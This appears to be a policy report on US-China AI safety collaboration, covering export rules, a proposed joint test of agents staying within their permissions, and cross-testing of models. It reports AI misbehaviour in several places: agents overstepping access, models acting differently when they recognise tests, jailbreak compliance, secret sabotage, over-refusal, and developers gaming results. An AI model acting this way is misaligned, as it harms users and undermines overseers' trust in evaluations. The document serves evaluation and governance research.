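In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and kept that position through 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. But most American safety papers had no foreign authors. A paper with authors from several countries counted once for each country, so some of these partnerships may have been fairly loose.

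More recent figures cover AI research in general. Will Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports WIRED's count for one of the field's main conferences. American and Chinese laboratories worked together on 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025. WIRED used an AI program to sort the papers, so small differences may not mean much.

Broader studies also suggest that international collaboration has peaked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and dated the peak to 2017–2021, followed by a split into rival networks from 2022 to 2025. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published by an Australian defence think tank, finds the same trend across many important technologies.

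These joint papers have not made the two governments trust each other on AI, perhaps partly because most of the authors work at universities, while companies build the most capable models and publish less about them. But a later official project would need researchers in both countries who know each other and can read each other's work critically, and joint publication can help provide them.

### Export and data rules

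A researcher who wants to work with a partner in a rival country usually has to check the partner against sanctions lists and the subject against a list of controlled goods and technologies. For Americans, the main rules are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. This section describes them as of late 2025, but officials can change them at short notice.

The regulations cover knowledge as well as goods. If an American engineer in Boston explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague there, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to colleagues who have become American citizens or permanent residents.

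Universities rely on a broad exception for fundamental research, which covers science that researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The regulations do not cover the results, so a Chinese student can help produce them without a licence. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, but the exception is lost if the sponsor can forbid publication.

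The exception for what the research produces does not automatically cover what the researchers use. A confidential program that a company lends to the project remains subject to the regulations, and so does any hardware. Many ordinary programs can still go to China without a licence, but someone has to check whether this one can.

Under the regulations, foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The list includes several Chinese universities with military ties and, since 2025, the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A listing makes cooperation harder but does not forbid all contact, because the regulations do not cover openly published research. The United States put Beihang University on the list in 2001, yet Beihang was among the Chinese institutions in the vehicle consortium, according to Peng's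 testimony.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in November it suspended the change for a year. An American university that wants to partner with a Chinese company therefore has to find out who owns the company and whether the suspension still applies.

Work on common standards has its own exemption. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the Biden administration allowed American companies to develop such standards with Chinese organisations. A test that the partners submit to an international standards body might benefit from this exemption.

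China also regulates how its researchers share data abroad. A Chinese organisation needs a government security review before it sends abroad anything the authorities class as "important data", a fairly vague category. Personal data may require a review or a standard contract, depending on its amount and sensitivity. Since March 2024, data from international academic cooperation has been exempt from these requirements if it contains neither important data nor personal data. Chinese researchers with government funding must also submit their data to their own institution before they give it to a foreign journal.

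China also restricts technology exports. Its catalogue requires a licence for some AI methods, including certain speech technologies and content recommendation systems. The state secrets law applies to everything, and researchers may not know in advance what an official will consider secret.

### A joint safety test

Suppose an American and a Chinese university want to build a public test of whether AI agents stop when their users tell them to. Neither university is on the Entity List, and they plan to publish all the tasks, code and results.

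| What they want to do | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Write the tasks and scoring code together | Permitted | It is fundamental research, with no personal or important data |
| Include a Chinese student in the United States | Permitted | The student works only on research that the team will publish |
| Run the test on open-weight models | Permitted | Anyone can already download them |
| Use a company's confidential testing software | May need an American licence | The software is an input, and the company has not published it |
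| Send advanced AI chips to the Chinese team | Needs an American licence | Hardware is not published research |
| Send Americans the chat records of Chinese users | May need a Chinese review or contract | The records contain personal data |
| Add a listed Chinese university | Needs a licence for anything the export regulations cover | The exception covers only the open research |
| Tell the Americans about an undisclosed flaw in another company's network software | Barred for the Chinese team | China's 2021 rules on software flaws forbid it |
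| Use classified material | Barred | Both countries' secrecy laws forbid it |

The ban on sharing software flaws could cause trouble even in this harmless project. An agent that ignores an order to stop might find a real weakness in a network program. The Chinese researchers could report the weakness to the program's maker, but they could not tell their American partners until it became public. The team would do better to run its agents only against programs it has written for the test.

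Intellectual property should be easier to handle than it was for batteries. The universities can release the test under an open licence, so neither has much to gain from owning it. They should still record what each brought to the project, as the clean energy researchers had to, in case one later wants to use its own part in a product.

Sharing results gets harder if the researchers' test is too successful and they find, for example, a set of instructions that makes several models ignore their users. They may want to keep the exact wording private until developers have fixed the problem, which most safety researchers would consider responsible. But if they agree to keep it secret, they can no longer be sure that this part counts as fundamental research. They might not need a licence to keep sharing it with each other, but a lawyer would have to check, and the Chinese team would have to ask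 whether its government now considers the wording sensitive.

A university may well decide that this is too much trouble for a test that its researchers could build alone. The two teams can reduce the risk by agreeing at the start that each will report dangerous findings from its own runs directly to the developers and share with the other only what it is ready to publish. They would lose some of the benefit of working together, but they could still compare their scores.

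## Which AI safety and security research the two countries could do together

Export and data rules allow American and Chinese researchers to do a good deal of AI safety research together. The case for doing so depends on the topic, because some research would also help a rival build better models or weapons. Most experts who have compared topics favour joint work on ways of checking claims about AI systems, common safety rules, and tests of whether AI systems escape human control. They are much more wary of jointly testing what AI systems know about weapons, even though both governments have reason to fear that knowledge.

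### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, in April 2025. They named four risks that a government runs when its researchers work with a rival's:

- The research could make AI systems everywhere more powerful as a side effect.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up, through the results or through access to the other side's experts and computers.
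- It could expose other secrets. Researchers who want to know how well an AI system could attack a power grid, for example, need to know how the operators defend it.
- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then graded four areas of research on each risk.

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
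|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a good subject for joint research because the person checking only has to confirm or refute a claim. Checking a company's claim that it trained its model on a particular dataset reveals only whether the claim is true, while trying to find out what data the company used may uncover secrets. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that each country knew in advance what the others could see. AI researchers from the two countries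 could work on ways to prove how much computing power a training run used, or on audits whose results outsiders can check.

Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as a common definition of an AI incident or the level of danger at which a company should hold back a model. They are the safest area because the drafters mostly write down what everyone already knows. The paper also counts joint reviews of the scientific literature as protocols. The two countries have already taken part in one, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI of May 2024, to which 30 countries contributed.

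Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to a computer cluster. A cluster for safety experiments can also train a harmful model, though each partner would be more likely to notice if the other tried this on shared machines.

Evaluations are riskier mainly because a good tester has to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for instance, that language models do much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A tester who shares such a technique is also sharing a way to make models more capable. Tests for hacking skill or weapons knowledge also require sensitive expertise. Bucknall and colleagues therefore found verification and protocols less difficult than the other two areas, though they did not advise against any of the four.

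### Where the ranking is weakest

Verification and evaluations get similar grades, differing by half a step on three of the risks and not at all on sabotage. The paper gives reasons for each grade but no rule for setting it, and none of its 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might well grade the areas differently. It also leaves out the benefits of each kind of research, which could easily outweigh a half-step difference in risk.

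Verification is also hard to separate from evaluation. Suppose a Chinese company claims that its model can't help anyone break into a bank. To check this, American researchers would have to try to make the model do it, which is an evaluation with all the usual risks. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove that a reported score came from a particular model without revealing the model. Such a proof would show that the company had reported its score honestly, but not that the test was any good. The low risk grades for verification therefore fit claims about computing power or training data much better than claims about what a model can do.

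Even checks on computing power can create security risks. Some proposed methods would rely on features built into AI chips, and designing those features may take detailed knowledge of the chips. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues add that a rival who helps to design a checking mechanism could plant a weakness to exploit later. They suggest developing such mechanisms in public and paying people who find flaws.

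A less encouraging reason protocols are easy is that writing them involves little new research. Drafters also face a trade-off over detail, because a general rule is safe to share but reveals little about how carefully either country works, while a full description of how a company guards its model's parameters would help a thief steal them. States and companies have long used standards to favour their own products, so even a dull technical protocol can cause a commercial dispute.

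### What other experts propose

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics that the two countries already discuss in similar terms, coding 430 passages from 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. The two sides agreed most on the need for reliable systems, on telling users how a system reaches its decisions, on consulting a wide range of experts, and on using AI itself for safety, for example to find flaws in software. They agreed least on privacy, liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information. The weak agreement on disclosure is discouraging for anyone who hopes that both countries will commit to publishing research.

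The documents from both countries called for testing, but for different purposes. The American tests were meant to measure how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could find on the internet. A Chinese safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", together with gambling and pornography, so it mainly tested whether a model says something forbidden. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text and removed the reference in a later draft.

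Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test AI systems for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep those abilities from terrorists and criminals. They would leave the reliability of ordinary commercial products to standards bodies, and the use of AI to improve AI safety to unofficial dialogues. They collected their documents in April 2024, so their evidence is dated, particularly on the American side, where much of it came from an executive order of President Biden's that the Trump administration has since rescinded.

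A conference in Singapore in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). This general research agenda marks some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would gain from sharing results even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. These include thresholds for unacceptable risk, some verification methods, and warnings that a new system could help criminals. The paper advises caution with methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model.

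The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), gives more attention to AI agents and open-weight models. Its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed. This shows that researchers at competing companies can agree on a list of research priorities, though it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

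The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have focused on the worst dangers. Participants called for coordinated action in their Ditchley statement, and in their Beijing statement they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself autonomously or deceiving regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, participants recommended research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an example of research that experts already want.

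These lists overlap a good deal, but partly because some of the same people wrote them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers. Yoshua Bengio and Mindermann worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues and on both Singapore documents, which cite that paper for the idea of mutual interest.

Chinese foreign policy experts provide more independent support, although they rank the topics differently. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would also exchange evaluation methods, provided China does not have to accept a framework the United States wrote alone. Both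 want to work on evaluations, one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues considered harder.

### Thirteen people on twelve topics

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel published a small poll on what the two governments could usefully discuss. Seven of his respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six were participants in unofficial dialogues or other AI safety work. They gave each of 12 topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its importance and one for the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on it.

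Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software, the free programs that both countries' computers depend on. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the ratings for value and feasibility, the top topics were AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; the danger from terrorists and other non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

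With so few respondents, the exact order of the topics means very little. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3 points, which could be enough to move a topic past the midpoint of the scale. Kimmel found his respondents through his own professional contacts and referrals, and the officials were all American. His questions were about talks between governments, and a former negotiator who expects little from those may still think that two universities could write a good test together.

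The difference between the groups is more believable than the ranking because it appeared on almost every topic and has an obvious explanation. The former officials had watched China break off dialogues over unrelated crises, while the others mostly knew the technical side, where the two countries' interests often coincide.

Of the former officials' two favourite ideas, only fixing security holes in open-source software involves joint research. It would protect both countries, and progress would be easy to see. But a list of unfixed holes could also be used to plan attacks, and China's rules on software flaws would stop Chinese researchers from sharing the ones they find. The two sides could still work together on better methods for writing and checking fixes.

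### 25% safer and 2% more capable

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) offers a rule of thumb for deciding what to share. If a method makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The idea is sound, because a Chinese AI accident could hurt Americans too, but there is no agreed definition of "25% safer" or "2% more capable".

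A tester would first have to decide what to count. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 8% of tasks, and a new training method reduces this to 6%. By that count the agent is 25% safer. In a hundred runs, though, a fall from eight cases to six could easily be luck. The number of runs a tester needs is roughly:

runs per version = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the rate before the change and q is the rate after it. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a fall from 8% to 6%, the formula gives about 2,500 runs of each version. For a 2% gain in capability, such as from solving 50% of problems to 51%, it gives about 39,000. Testers can use fewer runs if they give both versions the same problems, but the capability gain, which Sheehan wants to keep small, is much harder to measure than the fall.

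A method that improves an AI agent by about 2% on a test of single steps can improve it by about 50% on a test of whole tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 97%, it will finish 54% of the time. An official who wants to approve or block a method can therefore probably find a test that supports the decision.

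The safety figure has similar problems. It counts a misplaced file and a disabled hospital as one failure each, and it leaves out how much people use the system. If the agent fails 25% less often but its owners give it more than a third more work, the total number of failures rises. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that something as abstract as deception is hard to measure at all.

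Sheehan's rule is still useful for lopsided cases, which can be judged without precise numbers. Guest and Williams list several kinds of research that probably do little for capability, including detecting unusual behaviour and keeping systems safe when they interact with each other. Training a system not to seek money or influence might even make it less capable. But research can have unexpected uses. Work on how models function internally, which began as safety research, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

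### A shared test of whether agents stay within their access

One project that might pass Sheehan's rule is a test of whether AI agents use only the files, passwords and programs they have permission to use, even when using others would help them finish their work. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face shows why this matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "least privilege", the principle that an agent should have no more access than its task requires, first among its ten principles for managing agents.

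In a typical task, an agent on an imaginary company's computers would have to add up travel expenses from one folder, with instructions not to open any other. One receipt is missing, but there is a copy in the payroll folder, and an employee has left the password to that folder in a text file. The agent can report the missing receipt, or use the password and complete the sum. The test software records every file the agent opens, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

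An agent might also leave the payroll folder alone because it can't find the password. The researchers should therefore repeat each task with the agent allowed to use that folder. If an agent finds the receipt in 80% of the permitted runs but opens the folder in only 4% of the forbidden ones, it is able to break the rule but usually doesn't. If it finds the receipt in only 5% of the permitted runs, staying out of the folder in the forbidden runs is very weak evidence that it follows the rule.

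American and Chinese researchers would write the tasks and the scoring software together, which would also meet Cai's condition that neither side sets the rules alone. Each team would then run the test on the same open-weight model. If the model oversteps in 5% of tasks and each team does 1,000 runs, their counts of oversteps will often differ by ten or so by chance, but a gap of more than about 19 would suggest that they set up the test differently. Once their results agree, each country's developers would run new tasks on their own closed models, at home. This resembles the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, except that nobody would visit the other side's test site.

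The two countries' teams would exchange the tasks, the software and the full results for the open-weight model. For each closed model, the developers would send only its name, the number of runs and the two percentages. They would not share the model's parameters, its safety filters, the records of what it did or any account of how they fixed a problem. The teams could publish everything they exchanged, so nobody would have to negotiate over secrecy.

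### Who could cheat

The developers would have the best opportunities to game the test, because they could train a model on the tasks in advance. The two teams can make this harder. Each picks a secret random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, which commits the team to the number without revealing it. Once both fingerprints are published, the teams reveal their numbers, and a program combines them to generate new tasks that neither team could have predicted. A developer could still train its agents on similar tasks. This would do some good if the agents learned to respect limits in general, but they might learn to respect only the kinds of limits used in the test, such as staying out of a payroll folder.

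A developer could also run the test many times and report the best result. If an agent oversteps in 5% of tasks, the best of ten attempts with 200 tasks each will typically have a rate of about 2.6%. Or the developer could test a more cautious version of its model than the one it actually uses or sells. If the model is sold to the public, researchers in the other country may be able to buy access and repeat the test. They can't do that if the company uses the model only internally, so this kind of cheating would be hard to catch without better verification.

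The result could be wrong even if everyone is honest, because some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. The 2026 Singapore document describes how Apollo Research, a testing organisation, evaluated an Anthropic model that often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Such a model might suspect that an imaginary company with a password in a text file is a test. The researchers could make the files more realistic and check whether the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, but they couldn't rule the problem out.

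The figures for closed models would therefore not settle whether a rival's agents are safe. Each side might learn more from the joint work about how well the other understands the risks, and Sheehan hopes technical exchanges can build this kind of confidence. A team that proposes clever tasks and notices flaws in the scoring has clearly thought about how agents go wrong, and that understanding would be hard to fake over months of work on the same code.

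### Why a test for biological-weapon knowledge is harder

The two countries could also jointly test how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The four risks look quite different for the two projects.

| Risk | Test of agents' access | Test for biological-weapon knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI everywhere | Some, because businesses will buy more agents if they trust them | Little in general, but the score gives anyone building a weapons model a target |
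| Help for the rival | Some, if its agents are the less reliable ones | Serious, because methods for getting the best answers also make a model a better adviser on weapons |
| Exposed secrets | Little, because the company and its files are imaginary | Serious, because the questions show what a country's experts know |
| Sabotage | Little, if both teams publish the code and run it on isolated computers | Moderate, especially if a partner gets access to a model without safeguards |

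Doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the use of agents, according to the 2026 Singapore document, so a better access test could be worth a lot of money to companies in both countries. That is a reason to publish the test, so that neither country gets it first. Publishing questions about biological weapons, however, would be reckless, because writing them requires knowing where amateurs usually fail, and the correct answers explain how to get past those steps.

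Guest and Williams think it is safer to share tests for evading human oversight than tests for weapons knowledge, because a government can hardly use another country's disobedient AI system as a weapon against that country. They also point out that a government may prefer its rival not to know how dangerous the rival's own models are. Their distinction was clearer in 2024 than it is now, since an agent that can escape by breaking into other computers could also attack a bank. That is a good reason to leave the password in plain sight in the access test, so that the agent needs no hacking skill and the researchers don't have to teach each other any.

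The United States has little need for a joint biological test of open-weight models, because American experts can download a Chinese model and test it without revealing their questions to anyone. For closed models, a "double-blind" test might help, in which the tester can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see the questions. The 2025 Singapore document recommends research on this, but both countries would have to trust the computer that keeps the parameters and questions separate.

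The two governments can still discuss biological weapons, as Kimmel's respondents wanted, without exchanging test questions. They could agree on how much help from a model is too much, and each could then test its own models against that limit before release. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The governments could also work together on defences that don't involve AI models, such as getting DNA synthesis companies to check what customers want the DNA for.

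## How competing developers and governments test each other's models

AI rivals already test each other's models, though the American and Chinese governments have not announced a joint safety test. OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing American companies, tested each other's models by agreement in 2025. Friendly governments have run the same tests in separate laboratories to improve their testing methods. Governments and companies also test foreign models without the developer's help, as CAISI has done with several Chinese models.

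### Two competitors by agreement

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025).

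The testers used the public programming interfaces, which let any paying developer send requests to a model and read its answers. Companies usually put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, and both companies in this exercise relaxed some of theirs. With every filter on, the testers would often have learned only that a filter worked.

Anthropic used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals, for most of the work. The auditor started from 250 short instructions, played a user and invented the setting, such as a company where the model being tested could read files. Another copy of Claude then scored the tested model's behaviour, in nearly all cases without being told which model it was scoring. The scores for helping criminals came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

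No model from either company turned out to be badly misaligned, but all of them did some worrying things. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with bombs or terrorist attacks when their instructions encouraged them to cooperate, sometimes after one direct request. Claude Opus 4 did this too, though it usually took more persuading. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most of the tests, but it refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

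OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and made up more facts. In one test, Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that a user was trying to get a password out of it and that it would return an empty reply, but it then revealed the password.

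OpenAI could describe that case because it could read Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Neither company shared its models' parameters or training methods. They also didn't test each other's consumer products with all the filters on, so the results don't show what a criminal could have got out of ChatGPT.

Testers also made errors because they lacked practice with the other company's models. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between turns. OpenAI reused some attacks that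 people had devised against its own models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned readers not to treat the scores as a ranking. An American who tests a Chinese model alone can make the same mistakes and has nobody at the developer to point them out.

The exercise is still a good example of how rivals can make criticism believable, because each company published results that favoured its competitor. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. But the models had been on sale for some time, and OpenAI had replaced them with GPT-5 before the results came out, so neither company risked much. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing the tests would help more developers.

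### The institutes' network

The US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its exercises are meant mainly to improve members' methods, and the scores matter less.

The network's February 2025 exercise tested how well two open-weight models kept to safety rules in ten languages, including Mandarin. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. People and AI programs both graded the answers, and they did not always agree.

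The same members tried out tests of AI agents that July. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, according to *International joint testing exercise*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyberattack tests. Neither document lists the United States as a participant, although NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has since announced a list of testing practices that the network published.

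Laboratories can get different scores on the same test because they differ in what instructions and tools they give an agent, how many attempts they allow, and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it may use before they stop it. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these. For short hacking tasks, the British institute allows five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. CAISI has set a limit of one million tokens for a similar test and counts them differently.

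China does not appear among the participants in either exercise. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris as their country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association and the network do not seem to have announced any joint work since, although UK AISI reports that the network met again in Seoul in July 2026. A Chinese laboratory could still use what the network publishes without China joining, by running the same tests on the same open-weight models and publishing its scores, in keeping with Sheehan's parallel approach.

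### Why open weights need no permission

To test a closed model, an outsider needs an account with the developer, and the developer can see every question and close the account. If the developer releases the model's weights, outsiders can run the model themselves, and the developer can't see their questions or cut off their access. In April 2026, CAISI ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented American chips, so it could use secret questions without DeepSeek seeing them (CAISI, 2026).

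To avoid setting the model up badly, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first repeated a science test on which DeepSeek had published a score. After getting the same result, it ran its own tests.

American companies mostly keep their best models closed, but they give CAISI special access. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it test their models before release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI can therefore examine the best American models as well as any open Chinese model. Chinese testers have only the public versions of closed American models, and may struggle to get even those, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells access in mainland China. They can examine only American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, as freely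 as CAISI can examine DeepSeek's.

### What American testers found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first comparison in September 2025, running three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20% more programming and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The tests also covered hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

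CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. This finding and Lutnick's remarks made the jailbreak figures easy to dismiss in China, although those figures don't depend on anyone's politics.

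The study of DeepSeek V4 Pro is more careful. CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimated how able each model was and how difficult each task was from the same set of results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI put it eight months behind.

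DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a gap of about two months, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which tests are used. DeepSeek's model solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics competition, while GPT-5.5 solved them all. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it can't have picked them to make this model look bad. However, it developed the programming test itself and kept the questions secret. That stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also stops anyone in China from checking whether they are fair.

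*China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the German technology news site The Decoder, suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap between the US and China widening, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The two averaged different tests, so each may be right about the tests it used.

CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 93% on one mathematics test, slightly better than GPT-5's 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 74% for GPT-5. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was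 possibly harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

### The British comparison

In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. The institute used 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI had tested the same two Chinese models, so the two institutes' results can be compared.

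| Tester and subject | Chinese model | American model with a similar score | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
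| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2's hacking skill. Because they work together, their agreement is weaker support than agreement with a Chinese laboratory would be, but it makes it less likely that CAISI's figures are just politics. The British institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks its latest figures may slightly underestimate the Chinese models, because it didn't try any special methods to improve their performance. It also warns that the figures can't be used to predict whether Chinese developers will match the big jump in hacking skill that two American models made in April 2026.

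UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before the company released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

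The American models had their outer safeguards off, which is the right way to measure a model's skill but doesn't show what a criminal could use. Their public versions have safeguards that block some attacks, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the tests. A criminal who can't get past the American filters may well do more damage with the weaker Chinese model. Price matters too, because a full attempt at the network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

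Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and several foreign testers examined it within three months. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* gives three of the results. The security firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 simulated attacks, the most by any open-weight model it had tested. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos, which the company restricts because of its hacking skill. CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American systems. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its figure is less suspect because the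 other testers' results are consistent with it.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations test American models too. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a comparison of American and Chinese models in seven areas, including hacking, deception and self-replication. The laboratory sorted the models by risk into green, yellow and red zones in each area. No model reached a red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The laboratory could not rule out that most also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

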